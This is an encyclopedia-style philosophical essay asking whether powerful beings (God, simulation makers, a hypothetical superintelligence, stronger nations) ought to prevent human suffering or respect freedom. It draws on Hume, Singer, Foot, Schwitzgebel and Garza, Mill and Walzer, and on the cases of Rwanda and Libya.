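# The ethics of non-interference: should advanced beings prevent human suffering or leave people free?

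## What does it mean for a more powerful being to interfere?

The ethics of non-interference is the study of when a being with great power should stop people from suffering and when it should leave them to their own choices. The oldest version of the problem is the theological question of why God lets people murder one another and die of plague. Writers have since asked the same question about strong societies that come upon weaker ones, whoever might be running a simulated world, and superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at almost every kind of thinking. An *advanced being* is any agent whose power and knowledge far exceed those of the people it could help. *Intervention* is an act by such a being that changes what people choose, attempt or undergo, and *non-interference* is holding back when it could intervene.

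### The old dilemma

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of the problem in Part X of his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779). Philo, the dialogue's skeptic, says that "Epicurus's old questions are yet unanswered" and repeats them. If God is willing to prevent evil but unable, God is impotent. If God is able but unwilling, God is malevolent. If God is both able and willing, where does evil come from?

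It is doubtful that the argument comes from Epicurus. According to *Epicurus's Old Questions* (2018), it appears nowhere in his surviving texts and conflicts with what he wrote there about the gods, though Cicero and Sextus Empiricus have arguments much like it. Hume probably found it in the *Dictionary* of Pierre Bayle, who had quoted the Christian writer Lactantius (about 250–325). In *A Treatise on the Anger of God*, Lactantius lists four possibilities (the extra one is a God who is neither willing nor able). He answers that God can remove evils but does not wish to, because wisdom consists in telling good from bad and would have no use in a world without bad things. He compares people in such a world to infants in front of a splendid dinner, who never need to learn to choose because whatever they reach for will do them good. This is an argument for non-interference, since removing evils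 would also remove the need for wisdom, but it is not a strong one as it stands. Lactantius calls the gain from taking evils away "slight", which is hard to believe of a plague, and he does not explain why wisdom should need as much evil as there is.

Still, he had found the gap in the dilemma. If a being is good, knows about an evil and could prevent it, it does not follow that it will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Providence* explains that the argument also needs the premise that there can be no good reason for letting the evil happen.

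Philosophers can try to supply such a reason in two ways. A *theodicy* is an account of why a good and powerful God actually permits evil, such as Lactantius's appeal to wisdom. A *defense* claims only that God and evil could both exist, whatever God's actual reasons. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who drew the distinction, offers only a defense, which he says gives "at most what God's reason might possibly be" (quoted in Adams (1985), *Plantinga on the Problem of Evil*). Lewis (1993), in *Evil for freedom's sake?*, shows how little a defense requires. His example is that malice, torture and despair are among the best things in life, and that God shares out the good things unevenly, giving joy to some people and torture to others. Nobody believes this, but Lewis thinks it is possible, which is enough for a defense.

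Lewis, an atheist who wished believers well, preferred to look for a tentative theodicy that a Christian could find plausible without claiming to know God's mind. Hume's Philo similarly demands more than a possible explanation. He grants for the sake of argument that human misery is compatible with infinite power and goodness, but replies that mere compatibility is not enough to support his opponent's case. Likewise, a merely possible reason for holding back is of little use to any being that has to decide whether to act.

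### Beings other than God

The troublesome branch of the dilemma, in which a being is able but unwilling to prevent suffering, does not require the being to be divine. Bostrom (2003), in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, considers the possibility that a far more advanced civilization runs our world as a computer simulation. He writes that its makers would be "like gods" to us, since they created the world we see, can interfere in it even against its physical laws, and can monitor everything that happens. Bostrom puts the chance that we live in a simulation at about one in three, and the philosopher David Chalmers puts it at 25 percent or more, according to the Blog of the APA's *If We're Living in a Simulation, The Gods Might Be Crazy* (2024). These are personal estimates, and nobody has a good way to check them. But if someone does run our world, the question of why they allow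 suffering applies to them as much as it does to God.

Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, describe a thought experiment in which humans build a "God Machine", a computer that monitors every human mind and acts only when someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit murder, torture or rape. The person then changes their mind or forgets the whole thing, without noticing the intervention. The machine leaves petty theft alone, because Persson and Savulescu hold that interfering with freedom is bad in itself and justified only when it prevents something worse. They doubt that anyone will build the machine in the foreseeable future, if ever, but they are interested in how it compares with God, who on the Christian view has the same access to minds and the same power to block atrocious decisions, but does not use that power. Many people are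 comfortable with that God but recoil from the machine. Persson and Savulescu can find no good reason for the difference, and they count the machine's interventions in its favor.

### One attack, five interventions

Suppose a man gets into his car to go and kill a neighbor, and an advanced being knows what he intends. The being could remove his desire to kill. It could stop the attempt, for instance by giving his car a flat tire, or let him arrive but make his weapon harmless. It could warn the neighbor or try to persuade the man not to kill. Or it could let the attack happen and repair the damage afterwards.

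To see what the attacker loses in each case, we need to distinguish two freedoms. *Freedom of will* is the ability to decide to do something, and *freedom of action* is the ability to carry out that decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* describes Allison, who wakes from a nap and decides to walk her dog, unaware that a blizzard has piled snow against her front door. She has freedom of will but lacks freedom of action. If the door were clear but someone had brainwashed her during the nap into wanting the walk, she would walk her dog, but not freely, because the decision did not come from her own free will.

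The God Machine changes the attacker's wish itself, which is the deepest form of interference. The attacker loses freedom of will on this one matter. He also loses the use of his freedom of action, since, as Pugh (2017) points out in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, nobody can act on a desire that he is unable to form. The neighbor gets the most complete protection, with no attack, no fright and nothing to recover from. Persson and Savulescu think the trade is easy to accept, because any good in the freedom to commit murder is tiny compared with the harm to the victim. John Harris replies in *Moral Blindness* that being good means choosing, for a reason, not to do wrong, which is different from merely happening to do no evil. If he is right, the man whose wish vanishes has lost a chance to be good as well as a chance to be bad. That is a real loss to him,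 but it does not show that the neighbor should suffer to spare him from it.

If an observer punctures the tire of a man driving to kill his neighbor, the man loses freedom of action, perhaps only for an hour, but he still intends to kill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a murderous intention, and the effort to carry it out, as wrong in themselves even when the attempt fails and nobody is harmed. So the puncture may save the neighbor, or only delay the attack if the man has a spare, but it doesn't remove the man's guilt. Human beings intervene like this constantly. Pugh cites Christoph Bublitz for the view that one ought to prevent a murder even though doing so restricts the would-be murderer's freedom, and few people would disagree. Pugh's own example is harsher and more lasting. In *A Clockwork Orange*, the violent Alex undergoes a therapy that makes him too nauseous to carry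 out violence whenever he begins to intend it. The novel's chaplain thinks Alex has lost his power to choose. Pugh disagrees, because Alex can still want violence and decide on it, and has lost only the ability to do it.

Making the weapon harmless lets the attacker go further still. The philosopher T. J. Mawson imagines God turning a knife into "harmless jelly" before its point reaches the target. The man has still chosen, driven, knocked and struck, but the neighbor lives, with the memory of someone trying to kill him. Doing this once differs little from the flat tire, but if every attempt at murder failed, Mawson thinks people would not be free to murder at all. Lewis imagines God putting Stalin in a "playpen", where Stalin gives whatever orders he likes and, without his knowing, none of them ever hurts anyone. Lewis argues that Stalin's choices would be just as free as before but would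 matter much less, because nothing would be at stake.

Warning the neighbor interferes very little with the attacker's freedom. In van Inwagen's *The Magnitude, Duration, and Distribution of Evil* (1988), an imaginary skeptic complains that God could have told Abel not to turn his back on Cain, "without in any way diminishing Cain's free will". A neighbor who is warned in time can bolt the door or leave. The attacker can still choose to attack and try to carry it out, but he loses the advantage of surprise. Persuading the attacker interferes about as little, so long as the observer gives him reasons that he can weigh and reject. An observer that knew him well enough to find words that could not fail would, in effect, be changing his wish. Neither warning nor persuasion guarantees the neighbor's safety.

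Repairing the harm afterward leaves the attacker free both to will the killing and to carry it out. He loses only the permanence of the result. How much the neighbor gains depends on the observer's power. A being that could raise the dead might give him back everything except the terror and the pain, while a weaker one could perhaps close a wound. Lewis charges that God had ample warning of each crime and could have prevented it, stopped it midway or rescued the victims, but in many cases did none of these.

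When human beings witness an attack, they hardly consider the attacker's freedom in deciding whether to intervene. Lewis asks why we should not do as God does and leave victims to their fate, so that evildoers' freedom remains significant. He answers that our own significant freedom matters too, and that our help is fallible, so it restricts evildoers only very imperfectly. But he cannot explain why the attacker's freedom seems to count for nothing in our decision, when we would expect it to count for something and be outweighed. James Sterba, starting from the victim's freedoms, uses this point to argue against the existence of a good God.

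### What makes a will free

How much the attacker loses when his wish changes also depends on what free will is. *Libertarian free will* (unrelated to the political doctrine) is the power to choose in a way that prior causes do not settle. If the man has this power, a grudge he has nursed for years may incline him toward murder, but whether he will turn the car around remains open until he decides. *Compatibilism* is the view that a choice can be free even if prior causes settle it. Even if the grudge and his temper made the decision certain, a compatibilist can still call it free because it came from the man's own beliefs and desires.

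Which account of freedom is true matters a great deal for a being that could design or adjust people. Lewis argues that if compatibilism is true, God could determine everyone's choices through their characters so that nobody ever did evil, and they would be as free as anyone can be. Anyone who holds that God permits murder for the sake of freedom must therefore mean libertarian freedom, as Plantinga does.

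A compatibilist may still have reason to object to some adjustments. If the observer causes a sudden change of heart at the roadside, that looks a lot like the brainwashing of Allison, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes manipulation as a recognized problem for theories that define freedom only by how a person's desires fit together. Lewis also reports John Bishop's suggestion that constant divine management would spoil the value of loving relationships between God and creatures, even if it left compatibilist freedom intact. Lewis asks the reader to imagine one human being managing another in this way.

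### Harm from others, from oneself and from nature

The attack on the neighbor is harm that one person does to another. Hume's characters list many such harms, including oppression, violence, war, treachery and fraud. Philo concludes that "Man is the greatest enemy of man", but the pious Demea thinks the torments of disease and of the mind are far worse. Philosophers of religion call harm from wrong choices *moral evil*, and harm from disease, disaster and the like *natural evil*. The two overlap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a good deal of poverty and disease exists because of greed and hatred, or because people spend resources on wrongdoing, and on guarding against it, that they could have spent on cures.

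People also bring harm on themselves through choices that need not be wrong. Van Inwagen uses a story about "Earthquake Country" to show that suffering from natural causes can still result from what people do. Earthquakes happen only in this region, and everyone stays away until prospectors find gold at its edge. People who are by no means poor then move in, many with their families, and earthquakes kill or maim a large number of them. The story also shows how sources of harm can combine. The earthquakes kill people, but the settlers accepted that risk for themselves and for their children, who presumably had no say.

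An observer's excuse for not interfering varies from case to case. Curing a plague overrides nobody's decision to be ill, so an appeal to freedom does little to justify holding back without a further argument, and Lewis sets natural evil aside as too hard. Turning the prospector back at the border would save his life but take away his choice. That would be *paternalism*, overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. Stopping the attack would take away one man's choice for another man's benefit.

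### How advanced beings differ

Advanced beings differ in power, and an excuse for allowing suffering that works for a weak one may fail for a strong one. A doctor causes the pain of a vaccination because she has no other way to protect the patient. An atheist in a dialogue by the philosopher Jason Turner objects that God could "administer the vaccination without the needle". Lewis makes the general point that a being with unlimited power never has to put up with an evil as a means to something good, so its excuse must be that the good is logically impossible without allowing the evil. Freedom is a popular candidate because it seems to be a good of this kind.

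Some theologians deny that God has unlimited power. In *Free Will Defense*, Oord and Henry contrast a God who could override human freedom but chooses not to with the God of David Ray Griffin, who cannot. Critics of the self-limiting God ask why love does not move him to make exceptions for the worst cases. Critics of Griffin object that his God did not make the basic laws of reality, as most theists think a creator must have done. Strictly speaking, Griffin's God does not practice non-interference with free choices, since holding back requires being able to act.

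Powerful beings also differ in how well they can predict what people will do. An observer that knows for certain what the man in the car will do need not worry about mistakes, while a fallible one may puncture the tire of somebody driving over to apologize. If people have libertarian free will, even God's foreknowledge is disputed, because nothing that exists before a free choice guarantees its outcome. Some critics conclude that God would have to wait until people chose. The God Machine avoids this problem by reading decisions as they form. It might still malfunction or apply its rules badly. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review which acts it blocks, though no vote could permit the killing or torture of innocent people.

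Finally, an advanced being may have created the people it could help, or it may only have come across them. An older civilization that happens to be watching the road is a bystander. It did not make the man or his grudge, so any duty it has to the neighbor comes from its ability to help. A creator bears more responsibility because it set up the conditions in which people form grudges and knives cut. Even the free will defense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, leaves God responsible for the risk of making free creatures, though not for what they do. The makers of a simulation would also be creators, but unlike God they may have creators of their own. Bostrom points out that they could not be sure they were not living in a simulation themselves, so they would have to consider that someone might reward or punish them for their conduct.

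## Does the power to prevent suffering create a duty to prevent it?

The philosopher Peter Singer made the best-known argument that even bystanders have a duty to help simply because they can. He wrote it in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost about £464 million, and the rest of the world had given about £65 million.

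Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, defends a strong and a weak form of a principle about preventing harm. Under the strong form, we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Under the weak form, we ought to prevent something *very* bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Both forms require someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning to wade in, because muddy clothes hardly matter and the child's death does. This duty holds no matter how far away the child is or how many other people are standing around the pond.

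An advanced being would rarely have to make even a small sacrifice to prevent suffering. Duncan (2018), in a review of Mark Murphy's *God's Own Ethics*, imagines finding a button that would wipe out malaria with no bad side effects, and that only he can press. If he walked away because he couldn't be bothered, he would be failing to respond to a very strong reason to press it. The God of traditional belief has always had the power to wipe out malaria in the same way.

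The strong and weak forms can require different things when helping would take away somebody's freedom. Singer counts as sacrifices the helper's own losses, doing something wrong in itself, and failing to promote a moral good comparable to the harm. In the case of the man driving over to kill his neighbor, an observer applying the strong form has to compare the man's lost freedom with the neighbor's death, and it is hard to see how the freedom could matter as much. The weak form does not require the observer to step in if the man's freedom to kill has any moral significance, however little it matters beside a life. Someone who thinks that all freedom matters could therefore accept the weak form and still let the murder happen. Even the weak form requires help with malaria, where no such freedom is at stake.

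### Killing and letting die

Someone could reject both forms by holding that our only duty is to do no harm, so helping strangers is generous but never obligatory. *Peter Singer's Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, a study guide, replies that very few people think it would be fine to walk past a child drowning in a pond. A more moderate view is that we have duties to help, but they are weaker than our duties not to harm.

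The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains Philippa Foot's version of this view, which treats a harm as the end of a sequence of events. For Foot, someone does harm by starting the sequence or keeping it going when it would otherwise stop, and allows harm by removing a barrier that would have stopped it or by failing to stop it. The man in the car starts the sequence that kills the neighbor, while someone who just watches fails to stop it. Foot thinks allowing harm is usually easier to justify than doing it, because our rights against interference are generally stronger than our rights to aid.

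Warren Quinn tries to explain why duties not to harm should be stronger than duties to help. He argues that if other people could kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would in effect belong to the community, because he would never have the final say over it. This is a good reason for an advanced being not to kill one person to benefit five. But it does little to excuse a being that fails to prevent a killing it could stop without sacrificing anyone, unless the killer has a right not to be stopped.

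James Rachels used two cases to argue that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. In the first, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. In the second, Jones goes to the bathroom planning to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Rachels thinks Jones behaves as badly as Smith.

Several philosophers dispute this. Scott Hill points out that Jones could choose between killing the boy and letting him die, while Smith could not simply let him die. Hill adds a third man who finds his cousin drowning and kills him anyway, and judges this man worse than either Smith or Jones. Frances Kamm suggests that if killing the culprit would bring the boy back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Quinn replies that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, which need not match how bad the act is when it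 is unjustified. For example, the police need less reason than an ordinary citizen to enter a home without permission, but an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse.

Quinn's reply is the most plausible, but it does little to justify a silent observer's inaction. Even if allowing a death requires less justification than causing one, it still requires some, and Jones has none. The usual reasons for judging allowing more leniently also concern protecting the helper. Fiona Woollard argues that our bodies and belongings would not really be ours if we always had to use them for other people's needs. Kamm likewise notes that the alternative to letting someone die is interfering with the person who would have to help. But a being with unlimited power could save the neighbor without using up anything of its own.

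Jonathan Bennett's account leads to the same conclusion for a different reason. He suspects that killing seems worse than letting die largely because it is usually easy to avoid killing people and often hard to save them. He sees no moral difference when both are equally easy, as they would be for an all-powerful being. So even if the distinction excuses a person who doesn't give away all his money, it does not excuse an observer who could help without sacrificing anything.

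### Which excuses survive?

People who fail to help usually offer an excuse. The table shows how well the common ones apply to a being that is all-powerful and all-knowing, and to one that is powerful but can still run short of resources or make mistakes.

| Excuse | All-powerful, all-knowing being | Powerful but fallible being |
|---|---|---|
| Helping would cost me too much | Fails | Survives if the cost is comparable to the harm |
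| I didn't know | Fails | Survives for hidden harms and unforeseen side effects |
| I couldn't | Survives only where prevention would be logically impossible without losing some good | Survives more often |
| It was someone else's job | Fails if the others don't do it | Fails too, unless others will do it or would do it better |
| There would be no end to it | Fails as a complaint about exhaustion | Survives in part, since it has to choose whom to help first |

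Even when a fallible being has correctly identified a man who would cause harm, ignorance can excuse it for not stopping him, since it may not know what else would follow. Singer admits that people in rich countries once had a similar excuse for not helping people far away, because they could better judge what their neighbors needed. He thinks that fast communication and trained relief workers have mostly removed that excuse. An advanced being would likewise have less excuse as it learned more about us, and ignorance could hardly excuse it if it had chosen not to learn.

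Inability is a common excuse for a being with limited means. For an all-powerful one it works only where logic itself stands in the way, as Lewis pointed out. (A God who can only persuade would have a much broader excuse.)

People who excuse themselves because somebody else should act often argue that they owe only a fair share. On this view, if £5 from everyone in Singer's position would give the refugees enough, Singer need give only £5. He replies that this follows only if the others actually give. By the same reasoning, an advanced being could justifiably leave malaria to doctors who were about to eliminate it in their country, but could not justifiably have left the plague to doctors in 1348, who had no cure.

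Singer is unusually willing to accept endless moral demands. He concludes that, as the world stands, we ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering, and that if this seems outrageous, our ordinary standards are at fault. He allows people to do less if they would otherwise wear themselves out. He also considers whether people will ignore a moral code altogether if it asks too much of them, though he thinks the danger remote. Neither reason for asking less would apply to a tireless and perfectly good being.

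If an all-powerful being prevented everything bad that it could, it would intervene in people's lives constantly, and any harm from this would fall on them. Singer's principle allows for this, because it requires preventing something bad only when nothing of comparable moral importance is sacrificed, and a loss to the people helped may be of comparable importance. The being's only possible excuse for allowing suffering is therefore that helping would destroy something valuable enough to outweigh it. That excuse has to hold for each kind of suffering the being allows, and it is much more plausible for a bad career choice than for malaria.

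### What makers owe the people they make

A being that made both the pond and the drowning child has less excuse for not helping than a passer-by. If the makers of a simulated world write a plague into it, they start the sequence of events that kills people. On Foot's account, they are doing harm even if they never intervene again.

Murder is a less clear case, because the murderer's decision comes between the makers and the death. People sometimes say that God only allowed a murder and did not make it occur. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is best understood to mean that God made the murder possible but not certain. That difference matters morally, but it does not settle whether God did harm or allowed it. For example, a poisoner still kills her victim even if the doses had a 20 percent chance of failing.

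Quinn describes a passenger on a train heading toward some drowning people he wants to save. The passenger sees someone tied to the track and could stop the train, but lets it run on so that he can reach the drowning people. Quinn says that the passenger kills the person on the track, because the train is serving his purpose. Quinn did not design the example for creators, but a creator that lets the world harm people because the world's course serves its goals looks a lot like this passenger.

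The creator might reply that its victims would not exist without it. Schwitzgebel and Garza call this the objection from existential debt in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015). They imagine someone who builds a robot with a human range of thought and feeling that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After two years, the owner would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. When the robot protests, he calls it an ingrate that should be thankful for the time it has had.

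Schwitzgebel and Garza answer with the case of Ana and Vijay, who have a child and give him eight happy years. On his ninth birthday they decide they would rather buy a boat, and since nobody else can easily take him, they kill him painlessly. They would never have had him if they had known they would be paying for him until he was eighteen. Killing him is obviously monstrous, even though he owes his existence to them, and if that defense fails for Ana and Vijay, it is hard to see why it should work for the robot's owner.

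Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that makers owe their creations more than they owe strangers, because they are responsible both for the creatures' existence and for many of their features. They consider employment usually too weak a model for this relationship. Parenthood fits a maker who launches and shapes a mind that could not survive alone, and the relation of a god to a creature may fit best when the maker also controls the creature's surroundings. For example, someone running a game full of conscious characters could send disasters, raise the dead or restore an earlier version of the world. Schwitzgebel and Garza think this person would have "the obligations of a god", probably including a duty to prevent the characters' needless suffering. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, suggest similar duties toward artificial life in general, like those of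 an owner to a pet or a parent to a child.

If we would have these duties to people in our simulations, then anyone simulating us has them to us. But a duty to prevent *needless* suffering leaves open which suffering is needless. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, also say that makers should give self-respect and freedom to minds with the moral standing of humans. A creator's duty to protect its creatures can therefore conflict with its duty to leave them free. Parents face the same conflict and settle it by age, protecting a baby from almost everything and an adult child from very little. It is not obvious whether humanity is more like the baby or the adult child, and many of the people who suffer most are babies.

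Lincoln Cannon, a religious transhumanist, trusts that a compassionate posthuman God made our world. In *Would It Be Moral to Create a World like Ours?* (2012), he says that no specific evil is justified, but that a creator may be able to justify the *risk* of evil, because Cannon can make no sense of a world with opportunities for good and no such risk. Given how much evil there is, he thinks a compassionate creator must be after something greater than basic opportunities for good, namely other compassionate creators. They need capacities independent of their maker, who has to let go of them gradually, as a parent lets go of a child. Cannon adds that most of us take a similar risk when we have children.

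The comparison with parents shows that taking such a risk can be permissible. But a parent who rightly lets a child learn to swim must still rescue the child from drowning. Cannon could say that constant rescue would keep us dependent, and that may be true. It is much harder to believe that stopping one particular torture would have made the victim less compassionate or less creative. Ordinary parents also do not choose the laws of nature, and usually cannot cure their children's diseases.

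In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan asks his brother whether he would agree to build a world of eventual happiness if it required torturing one small child to death, and his brother says no. Bishop (2021), in *On the Significance of Assumptions about Divine Goodness and Divine Ontology*, argues that reasonable people may disagree about this. A perfectly good creator might settle for a safer, less ambitious universe, or make none, but someone else could see that as a failure of courage. But it seems wrong to call creating such a world courageous when the child bears the risk instead of the creator.

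### A God without duties

All of this assumes that duties like ours apply to whoever has the power. Brian Davies, a philosopher and Catholic priest, thinks they do not apply to God. In *The Problem of Evil and Modern Philosophy II*, he questions whether it makes sense to say that God is or is not morally good. He told Fordham Now, a university news site, that he rejects discussions of evil that start by treating God as "a moral agent subject to duties and obligations". One of his arguments, according to Thomistica's *Is God a Moral Agent?* (2011), is that Thomas Aquinas takes moral agents to be under a moral law, and God is not under any law.

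James Sterba, who compares God to a just state with duties to prevent evil, replies that a rational God must be subject to the moral law that binds all rational agents. Bishop thinks this would be a good answer to someone who said that God was a rational agent exempt from morality, but Davies's claim is more radical. On the classical view he draws from Aquinas, God is the source of everything that exists, not one being among others, and so is not "an" agent at all. We can truly call God rational, but only by analogy with human reason, and we cannot fully grasp what makes this true.

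If Davies is right, arguments about what a good agent would do in God's position don't apply to God. Bishop acknowledges that many analytic philosophers find this view unintelligible. Davies's reply also can't be used to defend any other advanced being. An older civilization or the makers of a simulation, however powerful, would still be agents among others.

Mark Murphy accepts that God is an agent but argues that God's reasons differ from ours. In *God's Own Ethics* he uses a distinction from the philosopher Joshua Gert. A *requiring* reason makes it irrational not to act unless something else counts against acting. A *justifying* reason makes an act sensible but optional. Enjoying music, for example, can justify learning the piano, but someone who enjoys music and doesn't learn isn't making a mistake. Murphy claims that our welfare gives God only justifying reasons, so God may eradicate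 malaria but doesn't need a greater good to justify leaving it alone.

In *Divine Rationality, Divine Morality, and Divine Love*, Murphy argues that an absolutely perfect being is not required to care for creatures by any of the standard explanations of why other people's good gives anyone a reason to act. Hobbes's followers appeal to our mutual vulnerability and need to cooperate, Hume's to natural sympathy, Aristotelians to what is proper to our kind, and Kantians to the fact that each of us is one person among others who are equally real. The first three explanations might also fail for some finite advanced beings. If a civilization had nothing to fear from us, felt no sympathy for us and belonged to a very different kind, only something like the Kantian reason, or Singer's assumption that suffering is simply bad, could bind it.

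Murphy's positive argument, as Duncan explains it, is that we should conceive of God's perfections as expansively as we reasonably can, and that a God with more discretion is more sovereign. A requirement to look after creatures would reduce that discretion. Murphy also holds that God doesn't make the universe better by helping us, because all intrinsic value is already in God and creatures are good only by sharing in it. He does accept one firm limit, that God may never intend evil. God may foresee that people will die of malaria, but may not aim at their deaths.

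Duncan sees no reason why a requirement to promote the good of creatures should make God less sovereign if a requirement to respect it does not. Murphy also says that intending evil would be incompatible with God's holiness, but Duncan doubts that holiness rules this out while allowing indifference to evil. *Murphy's Anselmian Theism and the Problem of Evil* also argues that even if nothing requires God to help, he may still have more motivating reason to help than not to. A perfectly free God would then act on that reason, and we should expect to see the help. This seems right, since people often do good things that nobody could demand of them, and we would be surprised if the best of all beings never did.

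A more general reply to both Davies and Murphy is that they save God's goodness by abandoning the usual meaning of "good". Commonweal's approving review of Davies says that God's goodness has nothing to do with human ideas of good behavior. But when people call a doctor or a king good, they partly mean that he would not watch a child die for no reason. Bishop similarly argues that if God, as our maker, may treat us however he likes, then his goodness is unintelligible to us and worship can only be submission to power.

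Those who side with Davies can answer that calling God good still means something. Bishop says that on the classical view we can be sure, for instance, that God does not hate anything he has made. That is some reassurance, but a sick person still can't tell from it whether to expect help.

Murphy responds by separating worship from allegiance. He thinks God's perfection makes God worthy of worship even if we cannot be confident that God is on our side. Allegiance depends on shared aims, so God would deserve it only by taking on further commitments, such as a promise that anyone who submits to God's will can have a life worth living on the whole. Murphy thinks this promise would also make God loving, because love requires a will to benefit the person loved. He therefore keeps the ordinary meaning of "loving", though he denies that God has to love anyone. The promise includes life after death,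 so it is compatible with any amount of suffering before death.

The philosopher Jeff Jordan asks what would happen if someone was better off for submitting to God but still had a life not worth living. Murphy doubts that this could happen, but says that submission would be reasonable even then. The person could not show that God had made a mistake, any more than the victim of a natural disaster could show that nature had.

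## When should a stronger society leave a weaker one alone?

Philosophers who defend non-interference between societies mostly have in mind governments that send armies abroad to help people. Such a government may misjudge what those people need, and it usually has interests of its own. An all-knowing and perfectly good God would have neither failing, so neither could excuse God for not intervening. Some of the philosophers' reasons may also not apply to an observer who is wiser and kinder than a government.

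### Freedom that a people has to win

In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill asked whether a free country may help another people overthrow its own rulers, and answered "as a general rule, No." He thought the only real test of whether a people is fit for free government is whether enough of them will face hardship and danger to get it. If they won't, outsiders can still remove the tyrant, but the freedom they hand over will have "nothing real, nothing permanent", because some general or the new government will soon take it away. Mill also thought the struggle makes people fitter for freedom, since they grow attached to what they have fought and sacrificed for.

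John Stuart Mill considers the objection that people can't learn the virtues of free citizens under a tyrant, so the tyrant has to go first. He says this would be conclusive if outsiders could give people lasting freedom. His rule against intervention therefore depends on a claim about how free institutions survive, which could turn out to be false.

The rule also applies only when a people faces its own rulers. If a foreign army keeps the tyrant in power, a failed revolt doesn't show how much the rebels value freedom, and other countries may step in to offset the foreign help. Mill thought the Hungarians were likely to win their war against Austria in 1849 until Russia intervened, and that Britain and France should have been ready to fight Russia to stop it. He wrote that "intervention to enforce non-intervention is always rightful", though not always prudent.

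Mill denied this protection to peoples he called "barbarous". He claimed that they would not follow rules that others followed toward them, and that foreign conquest would probably do them good. He thought their only right as nations was to treatment that would make them fit for independence as soon as possible. Mill had worked until 1858 for the East India Company, which governed much of India. In the full essay (*The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXI*, 1984), he defends Britain's takeover of the Indian state of Oude. British troops had protected its ruler from invasion and revolt, which removed the only checks on how badly he could govern. Mill concluded that Britain had been responsible for the resulting tyranny for fifty years and had been criminally slow to end it.

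Mill has a point that a power that keeps a bad ruler in place shares the blame for what he does. But Britain could have met that responsibility by withdrawing its troops. His exclusion of "barbarous" peoples is much harder to defend, since it lets the would-be conqueror decide who counts as barbarous. An advanced being might see all of us as Mill saw the people of Oude. His first reason would hardly matter to it, since it would not need us to keep any rules if we couldn't hurt it. His second would let it rule us whenever it judged this good for us.

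### When a government attacks its own people

The political philosopher Michael Walzer (1980), in *The Moral Standing of States*, relies more on the ignorance of outsiders. Foreigners have no direct experience of a country's loyalties and quarrels, so they must presume some "fit" between a people and its government. The government may still be illegitimate at home, and its citizens are free to rebel or not. If they decide not to, perhaps because they think they would lose, an invading army overrides that decision.

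Walzer's example is Nicaragua, where the Sandinista rebels lost a first round of fighting in 1978. Over the following months they negotiated a broader alliance, and their new partners made them commit to the kind of government they would set up. They won in 1979. Walzer argues that if a foreign army had rescued them in 1978, this bargaining would have stopped, and the foreign power and its favorite faction would have decided the character of the new government.

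Walzer allows intervention in three kinds of case. Outsiders may help a nation that is fighting to leave a larger state, join a civil war to counter another foreign power that has already joined it, or stop a government that is massacring or enslaving its own people. In 1980 he extended the third case to governments that expel very large numbers of their people. His example is India's invasion of East Pakistan in 1971, during the crisis that prompted Singer's essay on famine. He says India could have justified the invasion by citing the millions of refugees as easily as the tens of thousands of murders.

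The massacre exception fits Mill's reasoning, since people cannot win their freedom if their government has killed them. But Walzer deliberately excludes "ordinary" oppression, which leaves many victims without help. In *Arguing About War* (2004) he condemned the invasion of Iraq because no massacre, ethnic cleansing or mass enslavement was in progress. *A Few Words on Mill, Walzer, and Nonintervention* (2009) argues for allowing intervention beyond Walzer's three cases, with better criteria for judging when it is likely to do more good than harm.

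In 2005, the world's governments adopted a version of the massacre exception, known as the responsibility to protect. In paragraph 138 of the *2005 World Summit Outcome*, they accepted that each state must protect its populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. In paragraph 139, they agreed that other states should use peaceful means to help protect those populations. If peaceful means are inadequate and a government is "manifestly" failing to protect its people, the governments said they were prepared to take collective action through the UN Security Council "on a case-by-case basis". They did not promise to act, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto the use of force.

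Nardin writes in *From Right to Intervene to Duty to Protect* that debate has moved from Walzer's question, whether states have a right to intervene, to whether it might be wrong not to, as in Rwanda or Libya. If states have a duty to intervene, somebody has to decide which state must risk its soldiers.

### Rwanda, Libya and imposed democracy

Over about a hundred days in 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organized the killing of at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Two weeks after the killing began, the UN Security Council voted to cut its peacekeeping force from about 2,500 to 270. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the force, believed that 5,000 capable troops could have prevented much of the killing. In *Rwanda in Retrospect* (2000), the political scientist Alan Kuperman argued that the killing happened too fast for a distant army to stop most of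 it, but even he estimated that a large American operation would have saved about 125,000 Tutsi.

Outsiders did intervene in Libya. In March 2011, the Security Council authorized force to protect civilians as Muammar Gaddafi's army advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi. NATO's bombing helped the rebels overthrow him, and a second civil war broke out in 2014. Kuperman estimates that the intervention made the first war about six times longer and multiplied its deaths at least sevenfold. His estimate assumes that Gaddafi would otherwise have won quickly without a massacre, which nobody can verify. But in 2016 a British parliamentary committee concluded that ministers had acted on an exaggerated picture of the danger to civilians and had let a mission to protect them drift into regime change.

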